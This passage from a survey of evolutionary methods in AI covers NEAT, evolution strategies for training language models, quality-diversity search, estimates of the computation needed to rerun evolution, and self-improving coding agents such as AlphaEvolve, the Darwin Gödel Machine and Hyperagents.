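Here *E* counts the unmatched genes whose numbers lie beyond the range of the other network's, and *D* counts those whose numbers fall within it. *W* is the average difference between the weights of matching genes, *N* is the number of genes in the larger network (or 1 if both are small), and the three constants set how much each term matters. In most of the experiments, about three unmatched genes were enough to put two small networks in different species. NEAT then divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species, which stops one successful species from taking over.

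Every run starts with networks that have no hidden nodes, so the search begins with as few weights as possible and adds more only when they prove useful.

The hardest test was to balance two poles of different lengths on a moving cart, using sensors that gave positions but not speeds. NEAT needed 33,184 trials on average. The best method with fixed wiring needed 169,466, and an earlier method that evolved wiring needed 840,000. When the sensors also gave speeds, the lead over the fixed-wiring method nearly vanished, at 3,600 trials against 3,800. Stanley and Miikkulainen used this easier version to find out which parts of NEAT mattered, by removing them one at a time:

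| Version | Average trials to a solution | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting networks | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species, random starting networks | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth, ten hidden nodes from the start | 30,239 | 80% |

The averages leave out failed runs, so they make the weaker versions look better than they were. Crossover helped, perhaps because the innovation numbers keep it from cutting networks in unhelpful places. The experiments on the Santa Fe trail did not show such a benefit. But crossover mattered much less than starting with small networks and growing them.

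### Evolution strategies

NEAT's networks had at most a few dozen connections. For much larger networks, researchers turned to a modern form of the evolution strategies that Rechenberg and Schwefel had begun with dice. The algorithm keeps a single set of weights. In each generation it tries out many slightly altered copies, then shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored well:

*θ*ₜ = *θ*ₜ₋₁ + *α* × (1/*N*) × Σ *R*ₙ*ε*ₙ.

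- *θ* is the list of all the network's weights, and *t* counts the generations.
- *N* is the number of copies, and the sum Σ runs over all of them.
- *ε*ₙ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Copy *n* has the weights *θ*ₜ₋₁ + *σεₙ*, where *σ* sets how large the alterations are.
- *R*ₙ is the score of copy *n*, usually rescaled so that the scores in each generation average zero.
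- *α* sets how far the weights move.

In an example with one weight and two copies, the first copy has an *ε* of 0.5 and a rescaled score of 1, and the second has an *ε* of −0.3 and a rescaled score of −1. The average of the products is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4, so the weight rises by 0.4*α*. The second copy adds to the increase because it scored badly with a lower weight, which is evidence for raising the weight.

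With enough copies, this average points in the direction where the score, smoothed over nearby weights, rises fastest. The method therefore estimates a slope using only scores.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that evolution strategies could roughly match reinforcement learning on simulated robots and Atari games. The method was also easy to run across many machines, because each could regenerate the others' random numbers from shared seeds, so the machines had to exchange little more than scores. But it needed more trials than reinforcement learning, and for some years nobody used it to train all the weights of a network that had more than a few million.

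### Evolving the weights of language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, changing all the weights and using only 30 copies of the model per generation. In a task called Countdown, the models had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. A 7-billion-weight model's score rose from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent for the best reinforcement learning run. The smallest model's score rose from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5 per cent.

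Changing billions of weights separately for every copy is slow. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) generate the changes to each table of weights by multiplying two thin tables together. At the thinnest setting, a table with 4,096 rows and columns needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This made training about a hundred times faster with large populations. Given the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35 per cent on Countdown, against 23 per cent with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. A 14-billion-weight model rose from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. GRPO needed too much memory to run on that model, so the two methods could not be compared there.

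Other groups got less favourable results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO beat evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons on two small models. Most of the gaps were 3 or 4 points, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6 per cent with GRPO and 15.2 with evolution strategies. A model trained with evolution strategies also lost about a tenth of its earlier performance on a common-sense test, while GRPO caused no such loss. The evidence of forgetting comes from one model trained on 200 examples of one task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used four models and more data. Evolution strategies moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other skills. Ba and colleagues think the earlier result came from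 overfitting to a small training set, which seems plausible, though they still worry about the effect of repeated rounds of training.

The clearest advantage of evolution strategies appears when a model may try a problem many times. In one of Ba and colleagues' experiments, on a 3-billion-weight model, the results across six tasks were:

| Training | One answer correct | At least one of 32 correct |
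|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

On a 7-billion-weight model, evolution strategies slightly lowered the single-answer average, from 60.1 to 59.6 per cent. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of Qiu's co-authors, reports the same advantage on repeated attempts for models with up to 32 billion weights. GRPO and similar methods concentrate probability on answers that have already earned a reward, so a model can lose rarer routes to a solution. On one set of olympiad problems, a published reinforcement learning model had lost the ability to solve 49 problems that the original model could solve and gained 33 new ones. The version trained with evolution strategies had lost 15 and gained 56. Success over repeated attempts matters more than the single-answer average to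 a mathematician with a proof checker, which can reject the wrong answers.

Surprisingly, 30 random copies are enough to guide changes to billions of weights. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that a well-trained model is surrounded by altered versions that are better at particular tasks, so a random change has a fair chance of being an improvement. Ba and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer copies fits this explanation. Sarkar and colleagues also evolved a small language model from random weights, but they used populations of up to 1,048,576. The model predicted text slightly better than a similar-sized network of a different design trained with gradients, but evolving it took about 180 times as many processor hours.

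Most of these experiments score a single answer to a mathematics problem, so they provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) extends the method to such agents and tries to reduce the large amount of computation it needs by dividing the weights among several cooperating searches.

### Collecting different solutions

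An algorithm that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates may discard an unusual one whose descendants would eventually have scored higher. Quality-diversity search tries to avoid this by looking for many different kinds of solution and the best example of each.

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best-known version, MAP-Elites, in 2015. The engineer first chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The algorithm picks a candidate from the grid, mutates it, runs the child, and measures both its score and its features. The child enters the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there. A slow but unusual candidate can survive because it doesn't compete with fast, ordinary ones. The grid is an archive, a stored collection of earlier candidates from which the algorithm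 draws new parents. Some coding agents that rewrite themselves also use archives.

Mouret, Clune and others used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The features were the fractions of time that each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A search in simulation filled about 13,000 of them, each with a different gait. When the researchers damaged a leg, the real robot tried promising gaits from the grid, and within two minutes it had usually found one that worked. The researchers still had to choose the features, and a poor choice would have filled the grid with gaits whose differences did not help a damaged robot walk.

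POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Clune and Kenneth Stanley published in 2019, evolves the tasks as well. It pairs each simulated two-legged walker with a terrain that has features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground. From time to time, the algorithm mutates terrains and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, preferring those that differ from earlier terrains. Evolution strategies improve each walker on its own terrain. The algorithm also tries walkers on one another's terrains and replaces a terrain's current walker if another does better there.

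These transfers helped POET find better walkers. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on a bent knee. Its descendant on a terrain with stumps had to stand up to get over them, and when the algorithm moved it back to flat ground, it outperformed the shuffler. POET also produced walkers for terrains on which evolution strategies failed when they started from scratch. A training course that led directly from easy ground to the hardest terrains failed too. But the walkers' world had only a few adjustable features, so POET could not keep producing new kinds of tasks.

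In 2019 Clune proposed applying the same approach to AI as a whole. The usual plan is for people to discover the components of intelligence one by one and then assemble them. Clune's "AI-generating algorithms" would instead search for the whole system. Such an algorithm would need to discover network designs and learning rules, and generate the environments in which the networks learn. His main argument was that in machine learning, learned parts have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones once enough computing power was available. He also pointed out that evolution on Earth had already produced general intelligence this way. The objection is that evolution had an entire planet and hundreds of millions of years to do it.

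### The cost of blind variation

In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the argument that engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce human-level intelligence fairly soon because evolution did so without any. In one version of the argument, people could rerun evolution on computers if all else failed. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, Shulman and Bostrom calculated that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's Law, the historical trend of steadily cheaper computing.

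Their other difficulty is that the evolution of intelligence on Earth cannot, by itself, show that it was likely. Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion, everyone who asks how likely it was lives on a planet where it did evolve. If it was a fluke, a faithful rerun of evolution would probably fail, and an estimate of the resources needed would have to count all the planets where intelligence never evolved.

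How damaging this is depends partly on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Some hold that existing at all is evidence for theories on which there are many observers, and so for intelligence being fairly easy to evolve, while others disagree. Octopuses and crows provide evidence that largely avoids this dispute, because they evolved impressive problem-solving separately from primates, and people would exist whether or not they had. But this evidence bears only on what happened after those lineages split, by which time their common ancestor probably already had a simple nervous system.

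In a standard model, if evolution had to pass *n* very improbable steps while a planet was habitable, the planets where it succeeded would on average have 1/(*n* + 1) of their habitable time left. Earth may have about a billion years left out of five or six billion, which suggests around four or five such steps, not dozens. The model limits the number of steps but not how improbable each one was, so the argument from evolution holds only in a weaker form.

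In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. The foundation Open Philanthropy had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. One of her reference points, the "evolution anchor", was the computation performed by all animals from the first ones with neurons to modern humans. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives her estimate as about 10⁴¹ operations. That is more than a trillion times the computation in the largest known training runs. Cotra meant it as an upper bound that ought to be enough even if researchers found no better method.

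*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) questions whether Cotra's estimate is an upper bound, because it covers the animals' neurons but not the world they lived in, and simulating that world could add many orders of magnitude. A commenter on the post replied that very simple environments, run for an enormously long time, might be enough. At the commenter's figure of 10²⁵ operations per simulated second for the neurons, a billion years (about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds) would take roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, close to Cotra's total. Simulating an environment that needed as much computation as the neurons would only double this, but if it needed a million times as much, the neurons would be a negligible part of the total. POET's terrains took little computation to simulate, but nobody knows whether worlds that simple could produce anything like general intelligence.

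*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a more basic problem. To rerun evolution, someone has to define the set of designs to search, and nobody knows how to define one that contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently. Extra computation does not solve this problem, which is Koza's sufficiency problem on a vastly larger scale.

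## Agents that rewrite their own code under selection

A random change to a long program almost always breaks it, but a language model, given the program and a record of where it failed, can propose an edit that will probably run and has a fair chance of helping. Since 2023, researchers have used language models as the variation operator in evolutionary searches, first to improve algorithms and later to improve the agents that do the editing.

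### Edits instead of mutations

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) built the best-known system for evolving algorithms in this way, AlphaEvolve, at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. A controller then draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as examples, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with a passage of the parent's code to replace and the new text for it. The controller makes the replacement, runs the new program, and stores it with its score.

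In one illustration, the program is an image classifier. The model's reply begins with the reasoning that the network is too small and that a larger one will need protection against overfitting. It then increases the number of blocks from three to six and changes the training rule. A random mutation would be very unlikely to make two such complementary changes at once.

The rest of AlphaEvolve is conventional evolutionary computing. Its database borrows from MAP-Elites, so unusual programs can survive alongside the highest scorers. The system runs easy tests on new programs first, and only the promising ones go on to tests that need more computation. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve evolves programs of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. It also works better with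 stronger models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

AlphaEvolve evolves algorithms rather than agents. For many of its mathematical problems, the evolving program was a search procedure that had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Procedures good at making large early gains were later replaced by ones good at fine adjustments. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on the 49 that Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

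According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and engineers can read and debug it. The system also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in chip design and reports that it took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent.

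AlphaEvolve also produced a small loop of self-improvement. Gemini models propose its edits, and it made a routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up further could save at most another 4 per cent or so.

People still do much of the work of setting up a search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

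### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the change would be an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent. For example, a tool for running tests seems useful for a coding agent, but it may cause the agent's language model to make mistakes.

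Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with trial. Their agents write software. Each one consists of a foundation model, which is a large pretrained model such as a language model, and a harness, which is the code around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and workflow. The foundation model stays frozen and the harness evolves. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration then went as follows:

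1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a coding task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the program discards it. Children that do well enough go on to larger sets of tasks.
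5. The child joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

As a simplified version of the first step, suppose an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that scores 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.3, so the program is three times as likely to pick it. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.

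The design depends on the assumption that a coding agent that gets better at the benchmark will also get better at improving itself, because editing a harness is a coding task.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and people have checked that the problems are solvable. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The researchers tested agents in stages on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a child that passed the first ten tasks attempted 50 more, and one that then ranked among the top two with a score above 40 per cent attempted another 140. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

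| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with the model used during evolution (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

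The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. Such changes would help almost any model, which explains why they transferred to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the first harness, but gained 40 points from the evolved one. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there, but the agent evolved on Polyglot improved the SWE-bench Verified score by only 4.5 points.

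The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during evolution and 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The first agent scored almost the same on both. Some drop is to be expected when a program picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. In one version, the first agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agents never improved the editing. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other version had no archive, and each edit started from the latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad edit handicapped everything after it. The full system could return to an older agent or keep building on a weak one. This mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

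A run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks, and access to the models was expensive. The benchmark has since lost its value as a measure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Memorised problems can't fully explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because both agents used the same model. But a better harness may have helped the model reproduce fixes it had memorised, so the rise doesn't reliably show how much the agent improved at unfamiliar work.

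### Judging an agent by its descendants

A high-scoring agent may still produce low-scoring descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent). SICA, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as the first coding agent to edit its own full codebase, has the best agent so far do the editing.

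The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It divides the number of tests that the whole clade has passed by the number that the clade has taken. Take two agents that have two children each:

| | Agent's own tests | Its children's tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
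| Agent B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 34 of 60 (56.7%) |

A program that looks only at the agents' own scores would favour A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B, whose children have turned out better.

It still chooses the parent partly by chance. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred close to the clade's success rate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is wider for clades that have taken fewer tests, which gives agents with little-tested clades a chance of being chosen. If A and B were the only candidates, B would be chosen about four times in five at the start of a run. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, and with a tenth of it left B would be chosen more than 99 times in 100.

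When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to agents that had been tested more, the clade measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best score. Without the weighting, the correlation was 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. On Polyglot, the clade measure was well ahead with or without the weighting.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. It runs tests one at a time, mostly on agents that are doing well, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tests, even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows for about 55 agents after 800 tests.

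With the same first agent and up to 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on the SWE-bench subset from 40 to 56.7 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3 and SICA to 50. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests and did not complete all 800. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was two tasks out of 60, too few to show that judging clades produces better agents. The difference in computing time was much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 compared with 2,385 on Polyglot, partly because it could run many edits and tests at the same time.

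In a longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tested the evolved agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that was not used in its evolution. It solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the first agent and 39.6 per cent for SWE-agent, a leading human-engineered agent, running on the same model. The evolved agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent, so its harness was probably about as good as the human-engineered one.

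Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects their measure to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A program with access to the true long-run potential of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under assumptions such as that proofs use no resources. A success rate calculated from past tests only roughly estimates that potential, so the theorem helps explain the choice of measure but does not guarantee good results.

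### Learning from more than one failure

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines differ in how they choose a parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search procedure but changes the evidence that the editor sees. Ordinarily the editor gets the log of one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine sometimes gives it the same agent's logs from two tasks, so that it can look for a recurring weakness. At other times the editor gets logs from two agents of different lineages that attempted the same task. If one agent succeeded, the other can adopt what worked.

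Evidence from a second failure might help an editor find a fault. If a failed task depends on six parts of the harness, one of which is faulty, an editor with no other clues has a one in six chance of picking the right part. If the same fault caused a second failure, and the second task shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues develop this reasoning into a mathematical model and a simulation, in which the advantage disappears if the extra evidence does not make successful repairs more likely. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so for real harnesses.

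The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine both started from the same agent with the same small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and both had 200 tests and 24 edits. On the SWE-bench subset, the score rose from 68.3 per cent to 73.3 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3 with the Mendel Gödel Machine. On a Polyglot subset, it rose from 50.8 per cent to 77.9 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 93.2 with the Mendel Gödel Machine.

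Removing the comparison across tasks reduced the Polyglot result to 79.7 per cent, and removing the comparison across lineages reduced it to 74.6 per cent. The second result is lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, even though this version had a kind of edit that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacks. Chance is a plausible explanation, because Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs and a difference of a few points between runs probably means little. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 15-point lead on Polyglot.

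The transfer results support the same conclusion. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of repairs to large projects, the harness that the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's harness lowered it to 13.3 per cent.

The cross-lineage edit does what crossover was meant to do in genetic programming, but without moving code between agents. The weaker agent reads how the other one behaved and writes its own version of the useful behaviour, so the result fits its existing code. The method needs a history to work from, and early in a run there may be nothing useful to compare.

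### Editing the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. Getting better at most other tasks, such as writing poetry, does not make an agent better at editing its own code. The step that turned failure logs into proposals for changes was also handwritten for coding, and the agents could not change it.

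*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same first author, removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself too. The archive works much as before, and the rule for choosing parents stays fixed in the main experiments.

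On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues also tested them on two jobs that have little to do with coding skill. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores from five runs of each method:

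| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.59 | 0.348 |

Tossing a coin would get about half of the paper decisions right, but the first agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format. Much of the rise to 0.71 therefore came from fixing the format, which the methods that stayed at zero usually failed to do. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but they reached that level without anyone adapting them.

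In the transfer experiment, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0, and the evolved ones achieved 0.63. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave no improvement. The researchers then transferred the evolved meta agent and the evolved task agent separately. The meta agent alone gave an improvement of 0.62, and the task agent alone gave 0.10. The hyperagents had therefore learned something about making improvements that was useful beyond the tasks they had evolved on.

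The hyperagents' code offers some clues about what they had learned. They had written tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory for keeping notes, much as human engineers keep records. One note records that the latest version was accepting 94 per cent of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far, and the next note sets out a stricter procedure.

### Improvement without acceleration

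Self-improvement would accelerate if each round of editing made later rounds more productive. The transfer experiment comes closest to showing this, because the evolved meta agents were clearly better at making improvements than the original one. However, the advantage shrank in a longer test, in which Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents continue to evolve for 200 iterations on mathematics grading. Those with earlier experience had a head start, but they reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

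A benchmark score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so gains tend to shrink as scores approach that limit, even if the agent's ability to improve itself keeps growing. A fair test would need tasks that become harder as the agents get better.

All of these coding agents also depend on a foundation model that they do not change. Better models have raised their scores at least as much as better harnesses have. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the first agent solved 50.8 per cent of the Polyglot subset before any evolution, whereas the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had solved 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggested letting agents rewrite the scripts that train the model, but left this for future work because of the cost.

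Improving the model would require the agents to find better training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The results suggest that going from editing a harness to improving the underlying model is a large step, though these agents did not evolve through an archive and repeated selection, and such a search might do better.

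### Directed and blind variation

Biologists call mutations random because a mutation does not become more likely when it would benefit the organism, although some mutations are much more common than others. A language model's edits are not random in this sense, since the model proposes them to raise the score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues acknowledge this difference by putting "mutates" in quotation marks when describing AlphaEvolve.

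All the systems described above count as evolutionary algorithms, because the definition does not require variation to be undirected. Turing's plan for a child machine already allowed directed changes.

A more serious doubt is whether selection is still needed, but the experiments without an archive suggest that it is. Agents in those experiments made the same kind of informed edits, one after another, and improved little. The models had useful ideas about what to change, but they could not reliably tell which changes would work. If they could, the archive and the scores would add little, and the process would be ordinary engineering done by a machine.

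*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the edits made in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, across five language models and 16 tasks, using another model to label each edit. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. The edits most likely to raise the score brought in an outside software library, made the program more efficient or changed its structure. The result for outside libraries is the least certain, because the labels for that category failed a check against human judgement.

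The search was often wasteful. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Each run had 100 iterations, but the final program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program. Most of the effort went into branches that did not lead to the final program, as it does in blind evolution.

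Some of the later progress didn't need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard statistical method, using 24 trials for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. They also repeated the prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs. The new programs were almost never identical to the originals, but they typically recovered about three quarters of the score. These breakthroughs depend less on a lucky edit than those in Koza's experiments did, because the model can reach a similar result in several ways.

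The main change is that a language model brings knowledge learned from human code, whereas a blind search gets almost all of its information about what works from the fitness function. The language model therefore needs far fewer trials. Koza's ant needed about 408,000 programs for a reliable result, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents. The same knowledge may also narrow the search to designs that look sensible to a programmer. Few programmers would obtain the number 1 by dividing by zero, as one of Spector's evolved formulas did. The narrowing isn't complete, though. Google DeepMind quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as calling one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs counterintuitive.

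An editor can make directed changes only to something it understands. A language model can read a harness and find a likely fault, but no one can yet read billions of network weights in this way, so evolution strategies still change them at random.

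## What engineers specify and what selection decides

People often describe evolved agents as not fully specified by engineers. The phrase can mean that nobody wrote the design, that nobody chose it among alternatives, or that nobody understands it. All three are true of some evolved designs, but each can be true when the other two are false.

### Written, chosen and understood

After programmers have patched a bank's payment system for forty years, there may be nobody left at the bank who understands it, even though people wrote every line and chose every change. If an engineer writes five simple thermostat controllers and an automatic test installs the one that uses the least fuel, the engineer understands all five but did not choose the one that runs. With Dawkins's biomorphs, nobody wrote the nine numbers behind a particular drawing, but a person picked the drawing from a screen of alternatives,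 and anyone who reads the short drawing program can work out what the numbers do.

| Example | Did a person write it? | Did a person choose it? | Does anyone understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old payment system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat controller picked by a test | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biomorph | No | Yes | Yes |
| Koza's ant | No | No | Yes |
| Thompson's circuit (described below) | No | No | Partly |

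The first two columns need qualifying. Koza wrote the ant's parts, such as the test for food, but not their arrangement. People also choose the fitness function and usually decide to use the winning program. They are much like an employer who chooses an exam and hires whoever scores highest, without comparing the applicants.

### Who fixes each part of the process

Engineers using different methods leave different things open. In this table, "engineer" includes researchers.

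| Method | Building blocks | Variation | Fitness function | Parent selection | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | Programmer, within a programming language | Programmer makes each edit | Programmer or customer, through requirements and tests | Programmer decides which version to build on | Programmer or customer |
| Gradient-trained network | Engineer chooses the network's layout and the data | Training rule calculates each change to the weights | Engineer chooses the error to reduce | None; each step starts from the latest weights | Engineer sets a target or budget |
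| Genetic programming | Engineer chooses functions and terminals | Engineer sets the operators; chance decides where they act | Engineer | Engineer's rule, usually with some chance | Engineer sets a target or budget |
| Neuroevolution | Engineer chooses inputs, outputs and type of node; wiring may evolve | Engineer sets the kinds and sizes of change; chance does the rest | Engineer | Engineer's rule, usually with some chance | Engineer sets a target or budget |
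| Darwin Gödel Machine | Engineer supplies a frozen model and a first agent; agents add tools | Agent edits its own code, following a proposal from a handwritten procedure | Engineer chooses a benchmark | Engineer's formula, with some chance | Engineer sets the number of iterations |
| Hyperagents | Engineer supplies a frozen model and a first agent; agents add tools | Meta agent, which can rewrite itself | Engineer chooses the tasks and the scoring | Engineer's formula in the main experiments | Engineer sets the number of iterations |

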